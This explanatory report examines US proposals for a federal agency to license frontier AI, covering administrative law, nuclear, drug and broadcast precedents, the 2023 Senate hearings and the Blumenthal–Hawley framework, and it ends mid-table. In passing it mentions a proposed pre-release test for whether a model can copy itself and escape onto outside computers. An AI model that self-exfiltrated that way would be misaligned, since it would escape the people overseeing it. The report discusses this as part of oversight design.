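# Proposals for a federal agency to license frontier AI, and what they say about public participation

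## How licensing works and where the public can enter it

Frontier AI licensing would require developers to get the federal government's permission before training or releasing the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Bills define it by computing power, spending or capability. Since 2023, company leaders, researchers and members of Congress have proposed such licensing schemes for the United States, some run by a new agency and others by an existing department. As of December 2026, Congress has enacted none of them, though the executive branch reviews some models before release without a statute providing for it.

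The proposals differ over what would need permission, who would decide, and whether anyone besides the company and the agency could take part. Bills often leave that last question partly open, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, fills many of the gaps.

### What a license is

A license is government permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as training or releasing a model. The distinguishing feature of licensing is that the developer must apply and then wait for an official's approval, even if the official has found nothing wrong and is merely slow. Pre-release approval is a license for a finished model, which nobody may release until a public body consents. Other licenses cover a company, a facility or a training run.

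Under a registration requirement, the developer files its name and some facts about the model, then goes ahead. The government learns who is building what but has no power to refuse. Mandatory testing requires the developer to run certain tests, or to let someone else run them, but a bad result does not block release unless the statute makes passing a condition. In an audit, an outside examiner checks the developer's practices against a standard and reports the findings. Unlike a license requirement, an emergency stop order leaves the activity lawful until the government forbids it, so the official has to act first and show grounds.

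These categories overlap. A testing requirement becomes a license once no model may be released without passing. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives text) defines a license to include an agency's permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters, along with any "other form of permission". A "registration" that an agency can refuse is therefore legally a license, even if a bill's sponsors don't call it one.

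The classification affects the company that holds the permission. Under section 558 of the Act, also in the National Archives text, an agency must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it suspends or revokes a license. It may skip both steps if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. So a licensing agency has, from the start, something close to the power to order its own licensees to stop. It needs separate authority from Congress to halt a company that holds no license, because section 558 also limits agencies to sanctions authorized by law.

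### Rulemaking and adjudication

The Act divides binding agency decisions into rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency makes general rules that bind everyone they cover. Deciding how much computing power brings a model under a licensing requirement, or which tests an applicant must pass, would be rulemaking. In adjudication, an agency decides a particular case, such as one company's application. The Act expressly classifies licensing as adjudication.

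When an agency approves a drug, a dam or a pipeline, it answers one applicant's request, but the health, environmental and economic effects fall on the general public. The law professor Michael Asimow makes this point in *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (2023), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure. A decision to approve a frontier model's release would also answer one applicant's request while affecting the general public.

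Anyone can take part in rulemaking through a process called notice and comment. Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the agency to publish its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cite its legal authority. Since 2023 the notice must also link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. Interested persons may send in written data, views or arguments, and the agency decides whether to allow oral presentations as well. It issues the final rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, a requirement that courts have read as a duty to answer significant comments. Any interested person may also petition for a new rule or for the repeal of an old one.

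Section 553 has exceptions that matter for AI. It does not cover military or foreign affairs functions. Policy statements and interpretative rules need no notice. An agency can also skip notice if it has good cause to find public procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

Adjudication admits far fewer people, and how few depends on the wording of the licensing statute. If the statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", 5 U.S.C. § 554 requires a formal, trial-like proceeding. A neutral administrative law judge hears witnesses, whom the parties can usually cross-examine, and the decision must rest on the record. Section 557 forbids interested persons outside the agency to discuss the merits privately with the people deciding the case. The participants are the applicant and anyone else the agency admits as a party. An admitted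 outsider is called an intervenor and has rights such as filing evidence and appealing.

Even a statute with the right wording may not produce such a trial, because Section 554 exempts decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests, as well as the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions. A scheme that decided licenses solely on the results of model evaluations might fall under the first exemption, and one built around national security might fall under the second.

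Many licensing statutes do not contain the formula. Some of them require an evidentiary hearing with procedures of their own. Under others, neither Congress, the Constitution nor the agency's own rules require such a hearing, and the agency uses informal adjudication. According to Asimow, informal adjudication covers everything from a forest ranger's choice of who gets the last campsite to the approval of new drugs and the chartering of banks, and the decisions are too numerous to count.

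### The default when a statute prescribes no procedure

The leading case on informal adjudication is *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. The LTV Corp.* (1990). The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal insurer of private pension plans, had ordered LTV, a steel company in bankruptcy, to take back plans that the insurer had earlier terminated. A court of appeals found the procedure unfair because the insurer had neither told LTV what material it would rely on nor given it an adequate chance to answer. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that the order was an informal adjudication, that section 555 of the Act sets the minimum procedures for those, and that the minimum does not include the steps the lower court wanted. Courts may not add procedures of their own unless due process requires them, a principle the Court had already applied to rulemaking in *Vermont Yankee* (1978).

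LTV was itself subject to the order, and someone who objects to another company's license starts from an even weaker position. Under section 555, in the National Archives text, "an interested person may appear before an agency", but only "so far as the orderly conduct of public business permits". Asimow finds it unclear whether this means a right to speak or only to submit papers. In its early manual on the Act, the Justice Department favored a chance to confer with responsible staff.

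Section 555 also requires an agency that denies a written request to briefly explain why, and this has helped some outsiders. Asimow cites one ruling that an official had to explain the summary rejection of a county's objection, and another that the Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, had to give reasons for refusing a public hearing on a merger. But section 555 does not require an agency to announce that it has received an application, so people who might object may never hear of it. Section 558 requires agencies to handle license applications with "due regard" for "adversely affected persons" but sets no procedure for doing so.

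When a licensing statute doesn't specify procedures, the agency normally seeks public comment on general rules but can decide a single application informally, with almost no role for outsiders. Private meetings between the applicant and agency staff are ordinary in these informal decisions because the formal ban on them does not apply.

Congress or the agency can change this. The Comptroller invites public comment on each application for a bank charter and holds a non-evidentiary hearing if the office thinks one is needed. For hydropower licenses, statutes require public notice, several rounds of written and oral comment, and a final decision that explains how the agency resolved the disputed issues. Both are informal adjudications, so a bill could give the public a substantial part in model licensing without requiring a trial-like hearing for each application.

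Courts provide a further check, but only after the agency has acted. The general Act lets a "person aggrieved" by agency action sue, and a court can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency has not explained well enough for judges to assess. The person suing must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court could remedy, rather than general alarm about a product.

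### Applicant's hearings and public hearings

A bill may provide for a "hearing" without giving the public a way to take part. An applicant's hearing is one that only the regulated company may demand, for instance to contest a refusal or a fine. If the agency grants the license, the company has no reason to ask for a hearing and nobody else is entitled to one.

A public hearing lets people other than the applicant speak or present evidence, but the term covers very different events. Asimow describes public hearings on dams and pipelines as information-gathering exercises in which large numbers of people give their opinions. In an evidentiary hearing, by contrast, a neutral official weighs proof and may consider only the record. A person who speaks for three minutes at a public hearing may have no right to see the file, question the applicant's experts or appeal.

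### Nuclear, drug and broadcast licensing

On paper, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives outsiders unusually broad rights to take part in Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing. Section 189a lets "any person whose interest may be affected" by a licensing proceeding request a hearing, and the Commission must admit that person as a party. The Commission's own regulation, 10 CFR 2.309, narrows this right by requiring the person to submit a "contention", a specific objection with enough information to show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a material issue of law or fact.

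Anyone who fails at that step may also be unable to challenge the license in court, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al.* (2025). A company had applied in 2018 to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. Fasken Land and Minerals, a ranching, oil and gas business in the region, petitioned to intervene, and a licensing board rejected its petition after two days of oral argument on the various petitions. Fasken and a Texas state agency also commented on the draft environmental impact statement. When the Commission granted the license in 2021, Texas and Fasken sued and won in the court of appeals. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. The statute on review of NRC licenses allows only a "party aggrieved" to sue, a narrower phrase than the general Act's "person aggrieved", and commenting does not make anyone a party.

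The Pacific Legal Foundation's *What the Court got wrong in NRC v. Texas* objects that the Commission itself tightly controls who becomes a party; eleven had tried to intervene in the Texas case. The majority answered that a rejected intervenor can ask a court to review the rejection, as Fasken had done unsuccessfully.

Recent changes have mostly concerned speed. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and Executive Order 14300 both pushed the Commission toward faster licensing, and the order set a limit of 12 to 18 months, according to the NRC. In March 2026 the Commission proposed new hearing rules in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*, the draft would have ended discretionary intervention, the Commission's power to admit people who have no right to be parties.

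The Commission announced the final rule on October 30. Newsroom America reported in *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) that the rule sorts contested cases into three tracks, with most due to finish in about a year. Hearings will begin soon after the Commission admits a contention, instead of waiting for the staff's technical review as they did before. The Commission's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said the rule "preserves public participation", but intervenors may have to argue their case before the staff finishes its review.

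The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on certain licenses even if nobody objects. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for these hearings from May 15, 2026. In June the Commission moved to hold them near the start of a review instead of at the end, where they had traditionally served as a check on the staff's work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis described the June policy as a deregulatory step that also emphasizes early public participation in *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026).

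Drug approval works differently. A company that wants to sell a new drug sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a file of trial data, which the agency keeps confidential. Under its long-standing disclosure rules, the FDA does not confirm that an application exists before approval unless that fact is already public. As Asimow notes, the agency decides through meetings with the company and expert scrutiny of the data, without an evidentiary hearing. If the agency intends to refuse approval, the drug statute entitles the company to request a hearing. This is purely an applicant's hearing, in which no outsider can intervene. The public sees the process mainly through advisory committees, panels of outside members that usually meet in public and advise the agency but do not decide. The FDA chooses whether to consult a committee, members of the public can speak at its meetings, and the agency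 may depart from its vote. Opponents of an approval can petition the agency and then sue, but standing is a serious obstacle. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it neither prescribed nor used the drug.

In broadcasting, members of the public can challenge a license by filing a petition to deny. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gives public notice of an application for a station license and generally waits at least 30 days before granting it. During that time, any "party in interest" may file a petition with specific, sworn allegations that the grant would be against the public interest. If the petition raises a substantial and material question of fact, the FCC must hold a hearing. Otherwise it can reject the petition without one, as long as it gives reasons. For decades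 the FCC recognized mainly rival stations and others with an economic stake as parties in interest, until a federal appeals court ruled in 1966 that listeners could contest the renewal of WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that they accused of racial discrimination in its programming. Three years later the same court threw out the renewal.

The 1966 court doubted that the FCC could always represent listeners without their help. That doubt reflects the problem of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. An agency that deals with applicants every week and hears from nobody else is clearly at risk. Rights to object may not prevent capture, since an applicant's competitors can use them too. Objectors also need information, because nuclear contentions and petitions to deny both require specific facts, which outsiders will struggle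 to supply if they cannot see the application.

### Nine questions for each proposal

The same questions apply to every AI proposal from 2023 onward, and the answers show how far each one departs from the default.

1. What needs permission: the company, the training run, the finished model or its release?
2. Who decides, and does that body also promote the industry?
3. Can the public comment on the general rules, or does the bill waive notice and comment?
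4. Must the agency announce each application before it decides?
5. Is there a public hearing, or only an applicant's hearing?
6. Can an outsider intervene as a party, and what must that person show?
7. How much of the application file, including test results, becomes public, and when?
8. Does an advisory committee or other outside body advise on particular decisions, and who picks its members?
9. Who may sue over a license that the agency has granted, as well as over one it has refused?

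## What industry leaders and researchers asked for in 2023

Three Senate hearings in 2023 brought the idea of licensing frontier models to national attention. The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held them under its chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. The first was on May 16, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Richard Durbin was surprised that large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

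The witnesses that day were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The transcript of the July 25 hearing, which has the same main title as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), includes testimony from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. *Transcript* (Miller, 2023) lists Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, as witnesses on September 12.

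At least six of the nine wanted to require some form of permission before the most powerful models were released to the public. They said a lot about who should inspect the models, but much less about how an agency would reach a decision or who could object to it.

### What would need permission

Altman gave his most specific answer when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. He would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and models would have to pass those tests before deployment. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the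 agency.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed Altman on where the threshold should lie. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behavior, or helping to create novel biological agents.

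The choice of threshold affects when a license can apply. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but often learns what the model can do only by testing it afterward. A capability threshold therefore suits a license to release a model better than a license to train one. Altman seemed to want control at both points, since he also spoke of safety standards that a model should meet before training. But he told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that he didn't think the models of 2023 needed licensing. He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

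Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), suggested "licensing or registration requirements". This is looser than a call for licensing alone, because registration need not include a power to refuse. Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay on AI far more capable than people. They wanted inspections, audits and limits on deployment for efforts above a threshold of capability or resources, but wanted companies and open-source projects below it to remain free of licenses and audits.

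Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before a company released a system to something like 100 million people. The company would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside reviewers would judge it. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model run code and use the internet, and said an external agency should be satisfied about the cybersecurity risks before such a product comes out. A threshold based on the number of users could miss a dangerous model that only a few people use, and it would require a review of a mediocre chatbot if enough people used it.

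Amodei told the Senate Judiciary Committee that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release, with third parties and government national security experts among the testers. A model that failed could not lawfully be released, so he was in effect asking for a license requirement, though he never used the word "license" in his spoken testimony. His main reason was the risk that models would help people make biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying that risk with biosecurity experts and had found that existing models could supply some of the specialized knowledge needed, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from that trend, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

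He acknowledged that his proposal was weak because the science of testing was in its infancy. Without good measurement, he warned, the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". He expected that at some point a model would pass its tests and then prove unsafe, so he also wanted a power to recall or modify released models.

Bengio proposed licensing people and organizations. License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm, and would have to allow independent audits. He gave no numerical threshold, but said the government should define what counts as a dangerous system and keep revising the definition. Depending on its terms, a license for an organization could let the holder release several models without a new application for each, which would give people fewer chances to object to a particular model.

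Russell supported licensing but put more weight on what happens after release. His plan resembles an emergency stop order more than a license. Companies would have to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until they could show that the violation would never recur. He thought the threat of going out of business would push companies to understand their own systems.

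Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023, had the broadest scope of that year's designs. The company divided AI into applications, models and infrastructure. It would leave most applications to existing courts and agencies but require licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the risks, and have internal and external experts test the model before release. Data center operators would have to meet security standards to get a license, and developers of the most capable models would have to use licensed facilities. Licensing data centers would give the government a check on developers through their suppliers. It would also suit large cloud companies, including Microsoft, which can afford the required security more easily than small rivals.

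The researchers Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote the most cautious of the written designs, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which presented licensing as one option among several. They defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (general models adaptable to many tasks) that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They suggested training computation as a first way to find such models, but admitted that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

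Anderljung and colleagues set out three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a means of ensuring compliance. Licensing is one way to ensure compliance, and the alternative is a supervisory authority that identifies and punishes violations. They contemplated licenses for deployment and "potentially" for development. The case for licensing development rests on what they called the proliferation problem. Once a model has been stolen or its files published, refusing permission to deploy it achieves little. They also warned that overly heavy rules could stifle innovation.

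### Who would decide

Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell all wanted a new national agency. Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, since nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a license from a body "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Altman and Marcus agreed. Two years later, Altman asked Congress for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

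Marcus argued for a Cabinet-level organization because the risks were too many, and the technology was moving too fast, for existing agencies to keep up alongside their other work. Bengio gave two more reasons to the Senate Judiciary Committee near the end of the July hearing. He said that Congress cannot write every necessary protection into a statute because nobody knows what the rules should be in a year or two, and that if ten agencies regulated AI, the United States would have no single voice in talks with other countries. His first argument implies that the agency would write many of the important rules, including the tests, which makes public access to its rulemaking more important.

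Amodei was "agnostic" between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, but he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. In the OpenAI essay, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Microsoft wanted a new US regulator for highly capable models. In September Smith told the subcommittee that he supported licensing by an independent agency, and he praised the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had released a few days earlier.

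IBM's Montgomery instead urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, an approach the company calls precision regulation. The law would clearly define the riskiest uses and set the strictest rules for them. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine, and companies would have to assess the effects of high-risk systems, including testing them for bias. Existing regulators could enforce much of this without waiting for Congress to create a new agency.

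Graham asked Montgomery whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology. "I don't think so," she answered, though she allowed that some tools might need a license. Hirono pointed out that the same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud. This is a serious difficulty for the IBM approach, because a regulator who looks only at declared uses may miss the dangerous one. Montgomery softened her position during the morning. She agreed with Senator Chris Coons of Delaware that existing regulators lacked resources and powers, and when Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she told the Senate Judiciary Committee, "Oh, absolutely." But in her next answer she returned to regulating "the uses of the technology".

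Dally's view in September was close to IBM's original one. He wanted regulation to depend on the stakes of each application, so that a model recommending medical treatment would face stricter control than one adjusting a building's temperature. He also doubted that the United States could control the technology alone, because no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development.

Hartzog thought that much of what companies were offering was too weak. He considered transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles half measures. He wanted Congress to limit companies' power directly by imposing duties of loyalty to the people who rely on their systems and banning the most dangerous practices. A license would not necessarily achieve this, since an agency can license a company without considering whether its product should exist.

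### The senators' doubts about an agency

Hawley was the most skeptical senator about creating an agency. He told the witnesses in May that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been happening in the country for a century. He proposed instead to let anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company in federal court, alone or in a class action. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, such as in covering mass-produced misinformation. Hawley replied that the threat of a very large judgment would change companies' behavior well before any verdict.

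By July, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Blumenthal wanted an agency, but he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that agencies often become captives of industry and that private rights of action, which let people sue companies themselves, were "one very good check". The three witnesses nodded as he spoke. Such suits would let outsiders take part in enforcement, but usually only after someone had been harmed. They would not let a person contest the agency's decision to license a model.

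Marcus described another route to regulatory capture, in which rules are so burdensome that only the largest companies can comply, so regulation shuts out small competitors and changes little else. Altman had just made a similar point, arguing that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. That would spare small firms, but the agency would have only a handful of licensees, all rich and better informed than their regulator.

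An exchange in the May hearing illustrates the danger. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether anyone else was qualified, and Altman offered to send the senators recommendations. The offer was not improper, and much of the expertise was inside the companies. But an agency that hired its staff from lists written by its first licensee would start out close to the industry.

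Blumenthal worried more about an agency's money and expertise. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general. He told the company witnesses before the Senate Judiciary Committee that if an agency lacked scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He said that for every regulatory success, one could think of five failures, and he named the FDA as one of the agencies that had failed at times.

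In July, Russell said he had seen estimates that startups working on general AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic science outside medicine. He said no agency could match that, as part of his case for mandatory recalls, which would make companies spend their own money on proving that their systems were safe. Blumenthal, by contrast, wanted the new agency to fund safety research as well as enforce rules. Funding such research differs from promoting the industry's products, but an agency with budgets for both would need to keep them separate.

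### Independent experts

Nearly all the proposals would have let somebody outside the company examine the model. Altman wanted auditors to certify whether a model met the stated safety thresholds. Marcus wanted independent scientists to have access to models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, and to work closely with government to hold "the companies' feet to the fire". He distrusted the companies because OpenAI, he said, had promised to develop AI free of the need for financial return and seven years later was largely beholden to Microsoft.

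Bengio said academics in particular might do this well because many have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations, which makes them a good, if imperfect, yardstick. Russell's experience shows why the law might have to compel access. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had spent three years negotiating a research agreement with a large social media platform, which then backed out. An official at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, told him that about nine other people had reported the same thing.

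Testers' expertise matters as much as their independence. Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. He contrasted Anthropic, which had worked for months with leading biosecurity experts, with another company that he recalled had used graduate students for the same task. Amodei supported a high standard but thought a fixed list of requirements would become outdated. Anthropic had learned that a test could look reliable and later turn out not to be. He wanted a process that could be updated with new findings, as aviation rules had been when engineers learned more about why planes crash.

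Anderljung and colleagues included external scrutiny in their minimum safety standards, alongside risk assessment, deployment rules tied to the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. They expected outside experts to make assessments more rigorous and to "foster accountability to the public interest". The expert community was small, and the paper's contributors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and research institutes. The paper carried a notice that authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim.

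An independent expert can tell an agency that a model gives dangerous help with virology. Deciding whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and on whose behalf, depends partly on values, and a virologist has no special authority on those. Marcus's standard, that benefits must outweigh harms, requires that decision. He said his scientists would help evaluate solutions, and did not present them as representatives of the public.

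### The public

Of the nine witnesses, Altman came closest to asking that the public take part in decisions. He told Booker that the values AI systems follow, and the limits on their behavior, should be "set by society as a whole, by governments as a whole". Earlier he had told Coons that policymakers and the wider world needed tools for choosing those values. He was asking for public influence over how models behave, such as which requests they refuse, but not over whether OpenAI receives a license.

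In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went further, writing that both the governance of the most powerful systems and decisions about deploying them needed "strong public oversight", and that people around the world should decide democratically on the systems' limits and default behavior. They acknowledged that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. That same week OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI behavior, but did not commit to being bound by the results. OpenAI, a prospective licensee, therefore made the clearest call of 2023 for public involvement in deployment, and proposed to begin with projects it would fund itself.

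The public might also have had a part in writing standards. In his written statement, Altman suggested that the government bring together a broad range of experts and organizations to develop and update the requirements for licensed systems. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted "multi-stakeholder processes", in which companies, researchers and other affected groups work out standards together, and said that wider discussion in society would be needed. The organizers of such a process usually decide whom to invite, whereas anyone can take part in notice and comment. If Congress had created a licensing agency without changing the ordinary rulemaking procedure, the public would have had more opportunity to participate than either text asked for.

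The May and July witnesses said almost nothing about how the public could take part in decisions on individual applications. None of them proposed that the agency announce an application before deciding it, hold a public hearing or admit intervenors, or that members of the public be able to challenge a granted license in court. The written proposals from Microsoft and from Anderljung and colleagues concentrated on the duties of developers, and the OpenAI essay was too short to describe any procedure.

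The witnesses said more about disclosure. Altman favored publishing a model's test results, with its strengths and weaknesses, and letting independent bodies publish their own. Marcus wanted far more openness about training data, but told the Senate Judiciary Committee that not everyone in the public necessarily had to know exactly what was in a system, as long as an enforcement body could examine it. In July all three witnesses supported a duty to report serious failures, which Blumenthal compared to the public reporting of aviation accidents. Amodei distinguished this from Anthropic's pilot scheme for biological risks, which was meant more to warn other companies than to inform the public. Bengio thought some research on defenses against dangerous AI should be classified. An outsider who wanted to object to a license might therefore have seen a summary of the test results, but not necessarily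 the evidence behind it.

The senators and witnesses repeatedly cited existing agencies as models without discussing how differently those agencies treat outsiders. The FDA, which Marcus preferred, does not admit intervenors, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Graham preferred, does. Hirono came closest to raising the issue when she asked Altman and Marcus whether they had in mind an agency like the Federal Trade Commission, which polices companies mostly after the fact, or the Federal Communications Commission. Altman explained why very powerful AI would need licensing at all. Marcus chose the FDA, but added that he was not an expert on agencies and that the country would probably need elements of several.

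## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* on September 8, 2023, four days before their third hearing. It is an outline of about 500 words rather than a bill, and most of its sentences are recommendations to Congress. Its five parts cover licensing, legal liability, national security, transparency and consumer protection.

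The framework marked a change for Hawley, who had warned in May that agencies end up serving the companies they regulate. By July he was open to a mild license. He told Axios (2023) that he had in mind something closer to disclosure, with "some guardrails", and that a regime only the largest companies could comply with "would defeat the purpose". The framework went further by proposing a new regulator, but it also allowed the private lawsuits Hawley had preferred in May.

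### Who would need a license, and on what terms

The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with "an independent oversight body" if they developed either "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4 (OpenAI's most capable model at the time), or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators combined Altman's focus on powerful models with IBM's focus on risky uses. They did not define "sophisticated" by computing power, spending or test results. The GPT-4 example suggests a low threshold, because that model was already on the market and Altman had told Hirono that the models of 2023 didn't need licensing.

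The senators mentioned registration in one sentence and licensing in the next, without explaining how the two relate. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that go into a model) and adverse incident reporting. These conditions cover a company's practices, and the outline has no test that a model must pass and no level of risk that would rule out a release. Amodei had wanted a failed safety test to block a model. A company whose testing showed that its model helps people make biological weapons could still meet every listed condition.

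This resembles a professional license more than product approval. At a hearing in September 2024, Kennedy asked David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who advises on technology policy, what good licensing would do. Harris defended it by comparing it to law and medicine, where people who violate the profession's code can no longer practice, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript.

Press accounts differed on what would require a license. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a license to work on models like GPT-4 at all, while Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation* (2023) described a "license to deploy" a model. As with Bengio's proposal, outsiders would have fewer chances to object to a license for the company than to a license for each release.

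The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses". Read literally, this covers applicants but not companies that already hold a license, although the senators may well have meant both. WIRED reported that independent third parties would do the auditing, but the framework gives that power to the oversight body. The body would also cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general, an office both senators had held, enforce the same law. The body would also monitor and report on technological developments and AI's economic effects, including those on employment.

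To reduce regulatory capture, the senators wanted "strong conflict of interest rules" for the body's staff. They mentioned the revolving door, the movement of people between an agency and the companies it regulates, but did not specify a waiting period or a ban on owning shares. Such rules can stop an official from favoring a future employer, but an honest official who hears only from applicants can still gradually come to see the issues as they do.

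### What the public would receive

Several provisions would have given people information or rights:

- Developers would disclose "essential information" about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety to users and to companies deploying it, partly through simple disclosures.
- Independent researchers would get access to the data they need to evaluate a model's performance.
- The oversight body would run a public database on models and systems, which would include significant incidents and failures that cause harm.
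- Users would have a right to know that they are interacting with AI, and providers would watermark deepfakes or identify them by other technical means.
- Companies using AI in high-risk or consequential situations would tell people when it makes decisions, particularly adverse ones, and people would have a right to human review.
- Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.
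- People harmed by AI could sue the companies responsible.

The national security part contains nothing comparable. It proposes export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that grossly violate human rights.

The database would be the most useful of these provisions to someone opposing a license, but the outline sets no deadline for publishing information in it. Incident reports arrive after a model is in use. If the other information were published only at release, people could use the database to choose or criticize a product but not to contest its approval.

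### Lawsuits after harm

The private right to sue was the strongest power the framework offered ordinary people. It would apply when an AI system breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other "cognizable harms", meaning harms a court can recognize. Congress would also clarify that Section 230 does not protect AI companies from such claims. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) said these rights could bring a wave of lawsuits.

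A lawsuit for damages normally has to wait until someone has been hurt, and usually only that person can bring it. The court then considers whether the company wronged the plaintiff. Before granting a license, a regulator considers whether the public should bear the remaining risk of a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Someone who knows of a flaw at that stage can give the regulator a reason to delay the release or attach conditions. If a court hears about the flaw two years later, it can award money, but it cannot recall a model whose files people have already copied.

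Money is also a poor remedy for the largest harms, since the damage from a pandemic could exceed everything a developer owns. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, supported the liability provisions but proposed strengthening them. Because a malicious user may be unable to compensate victims, the group proposed letting victims collect from the developer as well. For damage above $100 million, the developer would have to pay even without proof of carelessness.

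Lawsuits do have advantages over public comment. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, and they don't depend on a regulator that may have grown close to the industry. The prospect of a large judgment can also make a company more careful before release, as Hawley had argued in May. But the company still decides how much risk to take, and outsiders influence that decision only through how much it expects lawsuits to cost.

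### The nine questions

| Question | Result | Relevant content of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What needs permission? | Provided in part | Covers developers of advanced general-purpose models and high-risk models, without separating training from release |
| 2. Who decides, and does that body promote the industry? | Provided | A new independent body, with no promotional work among its tasks |
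| 3. Can the public comment on general rules? | Not addressed | No waiver of the usual notice and comment |
| 4. Must the agency announce applications? | Not addressed | None |
| 5. Is there a public or an applicant's hearing? | Not addressed | Neither kind |
| 6. Can outsiders intervene? | Not addressed | None |
| 7. Does the application file become public? | Provided in part | A database on models and incidents, with no deadline and no mention of application files |
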